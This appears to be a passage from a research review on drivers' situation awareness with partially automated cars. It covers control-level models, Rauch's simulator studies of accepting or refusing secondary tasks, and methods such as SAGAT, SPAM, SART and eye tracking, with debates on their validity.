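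The model implies that the driver needs all the information the car needs, plus information about the car itself, so the two cannot divide the situation between them. If the sensors miss a lorry on the slip road, the driver has to see the lorry and also realise that the car is not responding to it. Kridalukmana and colleagues therefore recommend that the system make its decisions visible and its next actions predictable. This is good advice whether or not the car can be said to have "awareness".

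### How control passes between levels

A set of levels does not explain how control passes from one level to another. Michon raised this objection himself in 1985. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, quotes his view that a complete model should let control switch between levels "at the appropriate points in time". The mapping implies that overtaking takes more awareness than steering, but it does not explain why a driver who has followed a van for ten minutes starts to think about overtaking, or why one who is typing looks up and reconsiders.

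Hollnagel and colleagues object to the idea of switching, because it implies that control sits at only one level at a time. A driver can hold the lane, overtake and keep the fuel level in mind all at once. They describe four control loops that run simultaneously:

- Tracking keeps speed, distance and lane position steady.
- Regulating sets the target speed and the car's position relative to other traffic.
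- Monitoring follows the state of the car, the traffic and any hazards, and produces plans.
- Targeting sets the destination and the criteria for the trip.

Goals pass down through the loops, and feedback passes up. For instance, a new arrival time may lead to riskier manoeuvres, while a safety system that suddenly intervenes in tracking can disturb the driver's plans. The scheme suits partial automation because monitoring has its own loop. Hollnagel and colleagues rate tracking as highly automated and needing no attention, and watching for hazards as continuous and demanding, with little automation. A Level 2 driver therefore gives up the easiest loop but keeps one of the hardest. The scheme does not specify how large a disturbance must be before the driver changes plan.

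Boer and Hoedemaeker, in *Modeling Driver Behavior with Different Degrees of Automation*, propose a rule for this. Their drivers look for an option that is good enough, which means that its benefits exceed its costs:

w₁ × expediency + w₂ × pleasure + w₃ × thrill > w₄ × risk + w₅ × workload + w₆ × breach of social norms + w₇ × expense

Each weight w reflects how much that item matters to the driver. Suppose that following a lorry scores 0.5 for benefits and 0.3 for costs (made-up numbers). The driver stays behind it and does not look for a chance to overtake, even if overtaking would score better. If the lorry slows down and the benefits fall to 0.2, following it is no longer good enough. The driver considers another route and, if there is none, adds overtaking to the manoeuvres worth watching for. A strategic judgement thus changes what the driver attends to at the tactical level. Information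 also passes upwards, since average speed and the number of emergency manoeuvres affect how satisfied the driver is with the trip. Secondary tasks play a small part in the model, which counts time spent on a CD player towards pleasure.

Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, apply the same idea to switches between skills, such as holding a speed, keeping a gap and braking. A switch can be mandatory, as when traffic suddenly slows, or discretionary, as when a driver gets tired of following and decides to pass. At the rule-based level of their model, the driver watches for events that call for a switch and chooses a suitable skill. They leave the knowledge-based level to future work, so the model does not explain how drivers revise their goals.

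Goodrich and Boer also separate attending from acting, since people can do either without the other. A driver who properly supervises a Level 2 car attends to the road without steering, while a driver who is out of the loop neither attends nor steers.

The Würzburg cascade answers Michon's objection only for secondary tasks, where a surprise during a control glance sends the driver back to the decision level. This return is easier to observe than a comparison of benefits and drawbacks, because a researcher can see someone put down a phone. But the cascade is a verbal model and doesn't quantify how big the surprise has to be. The rule in Boer and Hoedemaeker's model, a weighted sum, could supply a figure if someone estimated its seven weights for each driver. However, they chose this rule only as a demonstration, and the true one might be different.

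Partial automation makes this gap more important. When a van ahead slows down, the driver of an ordinary car has to respond, but a Level 2 car normally slows down by itself. Fewer events then force the driver to stop typing, so looking back at the road depends more on the driver's own choice.

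## Measuring awareness by how drivers handle a secondary task

To study how drivers decide whether to take on a secondary task, researchers have to let them choose. In Rauch's experiments, a task appeared repeatedly along a simulated route, and drivers could accept or ignore it. She treated good choices as a sign of situation awareness and used this method in two studies, both of manual driving.

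### Offering a task

A question mark appears on the road ahead to offer the driver a secondary task, and the driver has a few seconds to accept before it disappears. Some offers come on easy stretches and others just before a conflict. Rauch timed the offers before a conflict so that drivers could in principle already see a sign of trouble. Outside town, for example, the question mark appeared 60 metres before the sign warning of a bend. In a street of parked cars, it appeared once one of them had begun to indicate. An earlier offer would reveal little about drivers' awareness, because it is not a mistake to accept a task before there is any sign of trouble to see.

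Rauch assigned different measures to the levels of her model:

- **Planning:** questionnaires about the driver's attitude to secondary tasks and their risks, together with age, sex, driving experience and lasting differences in how drivers handled the offers.
- **Decision:** whether the driver accepts, how long they hesitate, and whether they slow down in good time.
- **Control:** how often and how long the driver looks back at the road, and any corrections to the driving or the task along the way.

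Rauch uses driving errors and collisions to judge whether the driver's decisions and monitoring were adequate. Awareness is inferred separately, from how drivers handle the secondary task, so Rauch can check whether greater awareness goes with fewer errors. This separation helps with Flach's objection about circular reasoning.

Both studies used the same route, which had eight kinds of critical situation, each in three versions with good, moderate or poor cues. For instance, a broken-down car stood in a dip behind a warning triangle, behind a crest with a triangle before it, or behind a crest with no triangle. Three more versions added a complication, such as a car overtaking from behind as the driver approached the breakdown, for a total of 27 critical situations.

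### The number task

Thirty-two people took part in the number-task study, each driving for about 75 minutes. Eight served as a control group with no secondary task. For the others, a new digit from 1 to 3 appeared every 500 milliseconds on a display so low in the centre console that they could hardly see the road while reading it. They read the digits aloud while holding down a button on the steering wheel. The task ended after 5 seconds (ten digits) or when the driver released the button, and drivers could not pause it.

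The 24 drivers with a task formed three groups of eight. Two groups differed only in whether they had 3 or 5 seconds to accept an offer. The third, the blackout group, also had 3 seconds, but the view ahead went black while the driver held the button and the digits appeared there instead, so these drivers could not make control glances.

Each driver received 108 offers, 43 of them just before a critical situation. Drivers refused 22.9% overall, but 46% at pedestrian crossings and 42% at bends outside town. They also refused more often when the next bend was closer. So on average they took the road ahead into account.

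Reading time is harder to interpret. Drivers read for an average of 2.2 seconds in critical situations and 2.5 seconds elsewhere, as one would expect. In town, however, they read for longer in critical situations. Many had braked for the pedestrian first and then read digits while they waited, for an average of 2.9 seconds at crossings and 3.2 seconds at a red light. Reading for longer in a critical situation can therefore reflect good judgement, which would be mistaken for poor judgement if duration were the only measure.

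Having more time to decide seems to have helped. In the pedestrian situations, drivers given 5 seconds refused just under 20% of offers, compared with about half in the other groups, but they endangered pedestrians no more often than the control group did. They could wait to see what the pedestrian would do, slow down, and start reading when the car had almost stopped. Drivers given only 3 seconds made more errors than the control group when they accepted. This suggests that a message that can wait may be safer than a call the driver has to answer before it stops ringing, even if both take equally long.

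The blackout group refused 30.5% of offers, compared with 22.3% in the 3-second group and 15.9% in the 5-second group. With eight drivers in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. When blackout drivers accepted, they stopped the task after an average of 1.7 seconds, about as long as drivers usually tolerate looking away from the road. They had more collisions than the control group but did not make significantly more driving errors. They seem to have understood that they could not see the road and mostly adjusted for it.

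Drivers steered less well when they read for a long time. On straight roads, they read for the full 5 seconds on 125 occasions, long enough for a car at 90 km/h to cover 125 metres. In 41% of these cases they made no correction to their lane position during the task, and in 84% they made one or two corrections in the 2.5 seconds after it. Drivers who tended to read for longer also strayed more within their lane (r = 0.95), though this may be partly because a car has more time to drift in a longer interval.

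### Which hazards drivers missed

Rauch's criteria for an error depended on the situation, but included coming within 1 metre of another car, coming within 1 second of hitting it, or having to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared. Drivers who did the number task with the road still visible made more errors than the control group, while those who refused it made about as many. Collisions were also more common with the task, though there were only 13 in the study, nine of them with the car pulling out from the kerb.

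The effect of the task varied greatly between situations.

| Situation | What happened | Effect of doing the number task |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Someone stepped into the road, at a crossing or away from one | More errors in the 3-second group |
| Car pulling out | A parked car pulled out in front of the driver | More collisions |
| Breakdown | A stationary car blocked the lane | More errors in all three groups |
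| Car parking | The car ahead stopped to park | No clear increase in errors |
| Lost driver | The car ahead braked hard at a junction and turned off | No clear increase in errors |
| Choice of lane | Only the left-hand lane led straight on | No clear increase in errors |
| Bends | The road curved outside town | No clear increase in lane errors |

Rauch attributes this pattern to what drivers judged relevant before looking away. Drivers keep checking the car ahead even if they have misjudged the situation, but they may already have dismissed a parked car or a waiting pedestrian. Eight of the ten errors involving pedestrians happened where there was no crossing to suggest that the person might step out.

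The explanation is plausible, but the situations where the task showed no effect are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Drivers made an error in more than half of their encounters with the lost driver, with or without a task, which left less room for the task to increase errors. They made only eight errors with the parking car, too few to reveal a modest effect. The choice of lane was difficult because it contradicted what drivers expect at a junction, and looking at the road more might not have helped.

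Two opposing biases also complicate the comparison with the control group. Drivers did the task only when they had accepted it, presumably in situations they considered easier, which should have made the task look safer than it was. But drivers who accepted often contributed more of the cases, and they may have been less careful in general, which would make the task look more dangerous. It is hard to say which bias was larger.

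Drivers made more errors at the breakdown than the control group, even when they refused the task. Rauch suspects that deciding whether to accept it was enough to delay their reaction. If so, the method disturbs the awareness it is meant to measure. A buzzing phone might also disturb a driver's awareness, even if the driver doesn't answer it.

The breakdown scenario also showed how hard it is to watch two places at once. When another car was overtaking from behind, drivers refused 41% of offers, compared with 29% in the easy version, so many of them had noticed the added complication. Three drivers still collided with the overtaking car. The only collision in the easy version involved a driver who never noticed the broken-down car and drove through its simulated image without braking.

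### The menu task

The number task was a worst case, since few real devices force the driver to keep up with them. For the menu study, Rauch replaced it with a realistic information system that drivers could pause and resume. Sixteen new participants used a joystick to find items such as a radio station or the seat heating. Eight had a deep menu with four levels and few options on each, and eight had a broad menu with two levels of eight options. Both menus contained the same 64 functions. Rauch reused the control group from the number-task study.

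There were 76 offers, 34 of them before critical situations. Drivers had 3 seconds to accept and then 15 seconds to finish. They refused 27.8% of offers overall and more than half of those before critical situations outside town, where they refused clearly more often than drivers with the number task. Rauch attributes this to the extra work of deciding when to pause and resume, which is difficult to combine with steering through a bend.

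Drivers who accepted the secondary task took about 3 seconds to get through the opening screens and then spent 7.2 seconds in the menu. Scrolling to the next option took 0.5 seconds, but moving to another menu level took 1.4 seconds because drivers had to orient themselves on a new screen. Changing levels took even longer in critical situations outside town.

Rauch counted a gap of more than 3 seconds between two steps as an interruption. By this measure, drivers interrupted about 12% of tasks, mostly on reaching a new menu level. She had hoped to see them interrupt before the road became difficult. Instead, lane keeping and steering were already less steady in situations where they interrupted, so she concludes that most interruptions were reactions to trouble. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because a sharper bend could make even a driver who had seen it coming steer less steadily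 and stop using the menu.

Reacting late mattered most when drivers had little time. Once the parked car had begun to pull out, drivers who were already using the menu and had to stop using it often still made an error. At the breakdown, which drivers could usually see from further away, leaving the menu in time seemed to be enough, though few cases support this. Waiting was safest, and in 45% of the tasks that drivers accepted near the car pulling out, they started only after it had moved off.

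Being able to pause did not make the task measurably safer. Drivers made about as many errors with the menu as with the number task, and again had more collisions than the control group. Only drivers with the deep menu had significantly more errors and collisions than the control group, but they did not differ significantly from drivers with the broad menu. The eight drivers with the broad menu also behaved more cautiously, in that they took longer to accept the task, slowed down earlier, and tended to refuse more often. The study therefore cannot show whether the broad menu was safer or its users were more careful.

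### Where drivers looked

In *Worauf achtet der Fahrer?*, a companion dissertation on how drivers direct their attention, Metz (2009) analysed eye movements from the same two studies. While considering an offer, drivers looked at a smaller part of the scene and rested their eyes longer on each point. Metz interprets this as deeper processing, in which the driver forms the expectation that later guides the control glances.

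During the number task, drivers looked at the road only briefly and covered an even smaller area, because a new digit came every half-second. Drivers using the menu took longer looks at the road and covered a wider area. With both tasks, drivers spent a larger share of the time looking at the road when the situation was critical, and menu users also looked further to the sides. Because this increase appeared with two very different tasks, it is good evidence that drivers adapt their control glances to the demands of the road.

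How well drivers used a pause may depend on the menu they were using. When they interrupted the broad menu, their gaze spread over more of the scene, as if they were updating their picture of the traffic, but it stayed narrow when they interrupted the deep menu. Rauch suggests that drivers using the deep menu were still thinking about their place in it. If she is right, looking up from a device is not enough to restore awareness, and counting glances at the road would overestimate it.

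The evidence on what precedes a collision is more limited. Metz and colleagues examined 40 drivers, apparently the 24 with the number task and the 16 with the menu task. They linked collisions to too little attention to the road and to a wrong focus, which was present before and during the task. But collisions were rare, and only seven drivers in the number-task study had both a collision and a comparable situation without one while doing the task. These drivers looked at the road for a smaller share of the time when they crashed, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

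Metz therefore tested the idea about focus in two further simulator studies that did not depend on collisions. Drivers repeatedly approached a junction while the view went dark at intervals, so they saw the road in roughly the pattern of glances that a visual task produces. They pressed a button whenever something in the scene suddenly changed. They almost always noticed changes to vehicles approaching the junction, which mattered to them, but often missed changes to vehicles driving away from it, especially when they could see the road only briefly.

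It made no clear difference whether the change happened in the dark or in full view. Sudden movement normally attracts attention automatically, so drivers should have noticed the visible changes more often. Metz takes this as a sign that movement attracts attention only weakly when people alternate between two tasks, and that they then see mainly what they have decided to look for. The result supports Rauch's explanation of the pedestrian and the parked car, under more controlled conditions than her own route allowed. It also suggests that new drivers are at particular risk, because they are worse at judging what might become relevant.

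### Points and staged hazards

In both studies, drivers earned points for the secondary task and lost points for driving errors. In the number-task study, they gained 1 point per digit. They lost 10 points for speeding, driving too hesitantly or keeping their lane poorly, 20 for endangering someone, and 40 for colliding or leaving the road. The driver with the most points won a €20 book voucher.

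Drivers needed some incentive to read out random digits, but the incentive makes the refusal rates hard to transfer to real roads. A full task earned drivers 10 points and a collision lost them 40. Leaving aside the other deductions, a driver who cared only about points should have accepted a full task unless the chance of a collision was above one in four. Nobody would accept such a risk in real traffic. The drivers were told to put safety first, and their refusals suggest that they were not simply maximising points.

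The scoring may also have affected control glances. Drivers lost 20 points for missing or misreading a digit, the same penalty as for endangering another road user and twice the penalty for poor lane keeping. A driver who looked at the road for longer than half a second could miss a digit. Short glances in the number-task study are therefore weak evidence of how long drivers would choose to look. The menu study is a better guide because drivers lost only time by looking up.

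Rauch made the situations more critical than real traffic so that a driver who failed to adapt would probably crash. She therefore warns against interpreting the absolute number of errors, and only comparisons between groups are meaningful. Drivers met a critical situation every two to three minutes, and about 40% of the offers came just before one. They may have learned to treat the question mark as a warning. If so, they were more alert than drivers whose phones buzz at random, and the studies overestimate how well people choose when to take on a secondary task.

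The number-task drivers were also unusually well practised. All had at least three hours of training in the simulator, and most had taken part in other studies there. Each group had eight people, so one or two unusual drivers could change a result. Comparisons between situations are more reliable than those between groups because every driver went through every situation.

### Refusal as awareness or caution

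A driver who refuses a task may have recognised a hazard or may simply dislike doing two things at once. The best evidence for awareness comes from comparing the three versions of each situation. In both studies, drivers refused less often when the cues were poor. General caution would have led them to refuse equally often in every version, or more often where they could see less, so their refusals depended at least partly on what they had noticed. In the menu study, drivers who accepted the task when the cues were poor spent longer on the opening screens, apparently because they noticed the hazard only after accepting.

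In the number-task study, one driver refused 93% of offers, while eleven refused 15% or less. Older drivers refused more often (r = 0.44), although their driving was no different. So did drivers who rated secondary tasks as more distracting (r = 0.38). These differences between drivers seem to come from general policies, which belong to the planning level, and are weak evidence of how well someone understood the traffic.

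Refusing more tasks did not protect drivers much either. Those who made many driving errors did not accept significantly more tasks than those who made few, but they continued them for longer. How often drivers accepted tasks was also unrelated to how long they continued them. Rauch regards the two as separate ways of compensating for a secondary task, and a driver may use one without the other.

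The questionnaires do little to separate caution from awareness. In the number-task study, people who disliked interrupting a task read for longer (r = 0.40), and those who said they would stop when necessary read for less time. However, participants answered after the drive and may have been describing what they had just done. In the menu study, the links between attitudes and time spent on the task largely disappeared.

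For the menu study, Rauch scored how appropriately each driver handled the task by adding up the shares of tasks that the driver refused, started only after the critical situation, or finished before it. Drivers with higher scores made fewer errors (r = −0.56), and the score accounted for 31% of the variation in errors. With only 16 drivers, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and −0.8. The score also mixes awareness with caution, since a driver who refused every task without looking at the road would get the highest possible score.

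A fairer measure would be how much a driver's refusals depend on the situation. Suppose one driver refuses 60% of offers before hazards and 50% elsewhere, while another refuses 40% before hazards and 5% elsewhere. The second driver refuses less often but distinguishes much better between hazards and easy stretches. Even this measure would not show what the driver had noticed. Someone who refuses a task before the crest may have seen the warning triangle or may refuse at every crest, and a researcher would have to ask the driver to find out which.

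## Measuring awareness with probes, ratings and eye tracking

Researchers can also find out what drivers have noticed by questioning them or recording where they look. These methods don't need a secondary task that the driver can accept or refuse, so they also work when the driver is only supervising the car. They differ in how much of a driver's awareness they can measure.

| Method | What the driver does | What it can reach |
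|---|---|---|
| Questions in a frozen simulation (SAGAT) | Answers from memory while the scene is hidden | Perception, comprehension and projection |
| Questions during the drive (SPAM) | Answers one question at a time with the road in view | All three, mixed with how quickly the driver can look things up |
| Self-rating (SART) | Rates the situation and their own state afterwards | A general sense of understanding, without separating the three |
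| Gaze measures | Drives or supervises as usual | Part of perception |

### Questions in a frozen simulation

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. To use it, researchers first analyse the goals of driving, list what a driver needs to know to reach each one, and turn part of this list into questions. During the drive they stop the simulation, hide the scene, ask the questions and compare the answers with the simulator's record. They vary the questions and the timing of the stops so that drivers cannot prepare. Kaber and colleagues used SAGAT in their experiment with the phone and the parked car, with questions on perception, comprehension and projection.

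The usual score is the percentage of correct answers, which is hard to interpret. De Zwart, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *When is more actually better?*, interviewed five situation awareness specialists, who are also co-authors. One of them, Mark Young, asks whether a driver who gets seven out of ten questions right is 70% aware, especially if some questions matter more than others. Another, Endsley, warns that a single total hides trade-offs. For example, a display projected onto the windscreen may make drivers more aware of their speed but less aware of something else, without changing the total.

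Critics of SAGAT have argued that it tests memory. A driver may also respond correctly to something without being able to report it. De Zwart and colleagues describe a study by Lo and others in which train operators scored remarkably low on perception questions compared with comprehension and projection questions. They had apparently processed details that they could not name. If so, a wrong answer to a perception question does not prove that the driver missed the detail. Joost de Winter adds that there is little statistical evidence that the three levels are distinct, although SAGAT studies often report them separately.

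### Questions during the drive

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions drivers without pausing the drive. The researcher signals that a question is ready, the driver accepts it when able to, and the researcher asks it and times the answer. Because the road stays visible, a driver asked about a car in the left lane can check the mirror instead of relying on memory. A driver who already knows the answer should reply fastest, followed by one who knows where to look, and then by one who has lost track of the traffic.

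Slow answers can also mean that the driver was busy or wanted to be accurate. Drivers who can put off a question tend to answer it in quiet moments, when their awareness may be better than usual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) lists all these problems and reports that SPAM interfered with what people were doing in 40% of the studies examined.

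Interference is a particular concern with partial automation. A question about the left lane prompts a driver who has been typing to look there, so it may restore the awareness that the researcher wanted to test.

### Self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990, came from aviation. After the drive, people rate ten items from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Three items concern the demands of the situation: how unstable, complex and variable it was. Four concern the supply of attention: alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. The last three concern understanding: the quantity of information, its quality, and familiarity with the situation. The formula is:

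awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a driver has supervised a Level 2 car on a quiet motorway and rates the demand items 2, 3 and 2, the supply items 4, 3, 4 and 6, and the understanding items 5, 5 and 6. The ratings sum to 7 for demand, 17 for supply and 16 for understanding. The score is 16 − (7 − 17) = 26, on a scale that runs from −14 to 46.

Suppose another driver steers manually along the same road, pays closer attention to the traffic and rates understanding at 18. Manual driving takes more effort, so this driver rates demand at 12 and supply at 15. The score is 18 − (12 − 15) = 21. The supervising driver scores higher despite understanding less, because low demand and spare attention raise the score. These ratings are invented, but they show why SART is a risky way to compare manual driving with automation.

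A more basic problem is that people cannot rate their awareness of things they have missed. A driver who never noticed the car in the left lane has no reason to give a low rating. De Zwart and colleagues cite Endsley's finding that self-ratings are related more closely to people's confidence in their knowledge than to what they know. Self-ratings can therefore be useful as a measure of confidence, since a driver who is confident and wrong is probably less likely to look up than one who knows they have lost track.

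### Where drivers look

Researchers calibrate an eye tracker for each driver, divide the scene into areas such as the road ahead, the mirrors and the instruments, and record how often and how long the driver looks at each. They can do this continuously and on real roads, without asking the driver any questions. But a driver can look at a van without realizing that it is braking, and can notice movement without looking directly at it. Gaze therefore shows what the driver had a chance to perceive, and researchers have to infer comprehension and projection.

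Gaze measures do not consistently correlate with answers to probe questions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews from several fields, covers ten studies that compared gaze with SAGAT or a variant of it. Only four found a significant correlation for at least one gaze measure. Some of these correlations may be due to chance, since researchers can calculate many gaze measures from one recording.

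Gaze is also hard to interpret without knowing what the situation requires. *Gaze Patterns as a Measure of Situation Awareness in Take-Over Situations* (2023) reports on 31 drivers who took back control from a simulated Level 3 car. They checked the mirrors only when they had to change lanes, so treating drivers who had not checked them as unaware would have been wrong for those who had no need to. The only glance common to all scenarios was at the instruments when the takeover request came. Gaze did not differ meaningfully between takeovers with and without driving errors.

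### A comparison of methods under automation

Researchers from the Würzburg Institute for Traffic Sciences and the Singapore-ETH Centre tested the methods by deliberately creating different levels of awareness and checking which methods detected them (*Assessing Situation Awareness while Driving with Automation*, 2024). In a simulator, 41 people drove with automation in four conditions: Level 2, two versions of Level 3, and Level 3 with the scenery blacked out while the automation was on.

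Some measures separated the conditions more finely than others. Drivers' answers after the drive about what they had been able to see of the road during automation fell into three levels of awareness. Their answers about other aspects of awareness, and about what they perceived during the takeover request, fell into only two. Takeover reaction times matched the two-level pattern.

The questionnaire therefore detected more differences than the reaction times, but its three levels still did not separate two of the four conditions from each other. The loss of one level at the takeover request may mean that some drivers caught up once the car told them to look. The blackout was also an easy test, since any usable method should detect that drivers could not see the road.

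The questionnaire and reaction times agree when conditions are compared, but the individual drivers who knew least did not necessarily react most slowly. Reaction times also depend on factors other than awareness, such as whether a Level 2 driver already has their hands near the wheel.

### Weighting the questions by relevance

SAGAT normally weights every question equally, so a question about the colour of a billboard can count as much as one about what the car in front is doing. Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023), in *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*, tested whether giving the questions different weights made the score better at predicting how well drivers took over from Level 3 automation because of roadworks or an accident.

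The researchers drew on earlier studies to collect 56 pieces of information for the roadworks and 62 for the accident. In an online survey, 78 people rated how important each piece was for a safe takeover. The researchers converted the average ratings to a common scale and squared them to get weights. Squaring widens the relative differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, ratings of 0.9 and 0.3 become weights of 0.81 and 0.09, so a ratio of three to one becomes nine to one.

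Thirty-two people then took part in a simulator study. They read on a phone or tablet for about ten minutes until the car asked them to take over. Just before the countdown ended, the simulation froze and they answered 21 questions. The simulation then resumed, and they drove through the situation themselves.

In the roadworks scenario, weighting raised the average score from 46% to 56%, because drivers answered 71% of the highly and moderately important questions correctly but only 14% of the unimportant ones. Drivers thus seem to have attended first to what the survey participants considered important. In the accident scenario, weighting did not significantly change the average.

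Neither the weighted nor the unweighted total correlated with any measure of takeover performance in either scenario. Schwindt and colleagues suggest that the takeovers were too easy, that there were too few drivers, or that their performance measures were unsuitable. The freeze may also have contributed, because it gave drivers up to six minutes to think about a situation they had just seen. A question about whether they needed to change lanes could also have alerted them to the need, so they may have known more when they took over than their answers showed.

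Answers to some individual questions did correlate with performance. Drivers who knew a car was beside them at the accident took over earlier (r = −0.40), while those who knew which lanes the roadworks affected took over later (r = 0.43). It is unclear whether taking over earlier is better, since drivers who did so also tended to brake harder.

These correlations are also weak evidence. Testing 21 questions against eight performance measures in two scenarios takes 336 tests. About 17 of those would be significant by chance, and the paper reports seven. The study shows that relevance affects what drivers notice, but not that weighting improves the score.

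### Awareness and decisions

A takeover also tests how well a person steers and brakes. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, removed steering and braking from the task by asking people only to decide what to do. At Delft University of Technology, 32 students watched 1- to 20-second animated videos of a three-lane motorway as if they were in an automated car. In some videos, a car ahead in their lane braked to a standstill.

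After each video, the students chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing. They rated the danger, then rebuilt the scene in a top-down view by placing cars around their own and marking each as slower, faster or equally fast. The method resembles SAGAT, but a student's decision could not change the scene they later rebuilt.

Students made the right decision in 82% of cases. Those who decided well were no better at placing the right number of cars (ρ = 0.01) or at placing them in the right positions (ρ = −0.07). But they made fewer errors about the cars' speeds (ρ = −0.43). This correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the stricter 0.5% level that Lu and colleagues adopted. If it is real, it makes sense, because a driver needs to know the other cars' speeds to predict where they will be.

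Knowing about the nearest cars may matter more than knowing about all of them. Students correctly swerved right 90 times when a car blocked the left lane. In 31% of these cases, they did not place a nearby car in the left lane afterwards. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of a disconnect between awareness and decisions.

The disconnect seems smaller when only the lane a driver might move into is considered. To swerve right safely, a driver has to know that the right lane is free. Students who swerved right placed a car there in only 6% of cases, compared with 19% for those who braked. The difference was larger when the left lane was the free one, with 5% of those who swerved left wrongly placing a car there, compared with 35% of those who braked. Students' decisions therefore fitted their beliefs about the lane they might move into fairly well, even when they had forgotten the other lane.

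The cases where cars blocked both lanes and braking was correct are harder to explain. When rebuilding the scene, students who had braked omitted the car on the left 24% of the time and the one on the right 19% of the time. Some may have braked because they were unsure, which happened to be right. Others may have seen both cars but forgotten one, since up to 15 seconds could pass between the end of the video and the rebuilding.

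In the study's rebuilding task, students placed the cars less accurately after 1-second videos with a hazard than after those without one. Eye tracking suggested a reason. At the end of the 1-second videos, 10% of students were looking at the rear-view mirror if there was a hazard, compared with 48% if there was none.

### Computed estimates

Some researchers calculate what a driver is likely to know. Rehman (2020), in *Modelling Level 1 Situation Awareness in Driving*, built a simulated driver called QN-ACT-R-SA, which covers perception only. It combines a general model of human thinking with a rule for where people look. The rule is based on how noticeable something is, how much effort it takes to look at it, how often it provides new information and how valuable that information is. The simulated driver looks around a simulated road, stores what it looks at in memory and answers SAGAT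 questions from that memory.

In the first of three tests, the simulated driver's average SAGAT scores on easy and complex roads were typically within about 3.5 points of those of human drivers, who averaged 72 out of 100. In a later test, which used data from an earlier experiment on adaptive cruise control and phone use, the typical error was 4.9 points. The human averages seem to have varied by only about 4.8 points between conditions, so guessing 72 for every condition would have been about as accurate. Rehman's model also predicts group averages, so it cannot show whether a particular driver has seen the lorry.

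*Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Suchan and Osterloh, 2023) describes SituWare, a project at the German Aerospace Center that estimates an individual driver's awareness. An eye tracker provides the probability that the driver has looked at each vehicle, and a memory model accounts for forgetting. The system then applies logical rules about lanes, gaps and lane changes to estimate how the driver interprets the scene and expects it to develop. It compares this estimate with the car's sensor data, ranks the differences and directs the driver's attention to the most important one. For instance, if the driver has not looked at a car coming up in the left lane, the system might point it out before the driver moves over.

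SituWare covers perception, comprehension and projection, but it derives them from rules and gaze, and a driver may have looked at a car without understanding its speed. It also treats the sensor data as the truth, so it is wrong when the sensors miss a lorry that the driver sees. Level 2 drivers have to supervise the automation because its sensors can miss things.

### The charge of circularity

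Flach's charge of circularity applies most clearly to crash investigation, where the crash may be the only evidence that the driver had lost awareness. Blaming the crash on lost awareness then adds nothing to the fact that the driver crashed, and it cannot be proved wrong. In the interviews by de Zwart and colleagues, Young similarly complains that it is easy to say a driver lost awareness, but that this does not help to explain what happened.

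*Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) describes the same reasoning in research on mode awareness, which is knowing which automation mode is active. Researchers often infer awareness from behaviour that suits the active mode and confusion from behaviour that doesn't. But a driver in a Level 2 car may read a message while knowing which mode is active.

The usual reply is that researchers must measure awareness separately from the outcome it is meant to explain. SAGAT does this, because a driver who crashes can still have answered every question about the parked car correctly. Rauch's method of offering tasks does so less directly. Gaze can also be an independent measure, but not if the researcher scores it against what a good driver would have done. De Winter suggests running a self-driving model in the background and lowering a driver's awareness score when, for example, the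 driver fails to check a mirror at the expected time, but he recognises the danger that this score would measure performance.

This reply seems to meet the objection in principle. However, once researchers measure awareness separately, it may turn out not to predict performance, as in the Darmstadt study. Schwindt and colleagues had reasonable explanations for that result, but if researchers explain away every such result, the theory is again impossible to disprove. Whether awareness is a useful explanation therefore depends on how well it predicts performance across many studies.

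### How well awareness predicts performance

Endsley's 2021 analysis covers 243 studies from many fields. SAGAT detected 94% of the differences that researchers expected between conditions, compared with 73% for other questions asked during the task and 64% for SPAM. The correlation with performance averaged 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, or 21% and 17% of the variation in performance. Endsley concluded that SAGAT does not rely too heavily on memory or disrupt performance.

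The 94% applies to studies that used SAGAT as intended. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports 85.5% across all the SAGAT studies in the analysis. Both figures are based on the assumption that the expected differences really existed, and they may be too high if studies that found no difference were less likely to be published. Endsley also invented SAGAT, so an independent analysis would be useful.

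The correlations have drawn more criticism. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object to selecting results by their statistical significance. In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.26, many studies of this size would find nothing significant, and any significant positive correlation would be at least 0.44. Averaging only the significant results would make a weak relationship look moderate, however many studies were included.

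The same critics, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), then combined 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness, in *The validity of situation awareness for performance*. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, so awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. Including more measures may explain some of the gap between this average and Endsley's. But none of the ten measures had an average much above a medium-sized effect, so a few bad measures cannot explain the whole gap. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 265 results from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

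People who know more about a situation probably tend to perform somewhat better. The strength of this relationship is less certain for driving, because all three analyses cover many kinds of work. Results also varied widely in the 2022 analysis, so a result from one task may not apply to another. An interface that improves awareness may therefore improve safety very little.

### How much awareness is enough

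Even a strong correlation would not show how much awareness drivers need to be safe. If drivers answer 72% of questions correctly with one display and 65% with another, the first display keeps them better informed, but they might be safe with either display, or with neither. De Zwart and colleagues argue that such relative scores are not enough to determine this, and that researchers need a criterion linking awareness to safety.

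They propose that society first choose a safety indicator, such as the shortest time to collision during a drive, and decide what value is acceptable. Researchers would then establish how awareness relates to that indicator and how uncertain the relationship is. This would give two awareness thresholds. Driving would count as unsafe below the lower threshold and safe above the higher one, and would not be classified as either in between.

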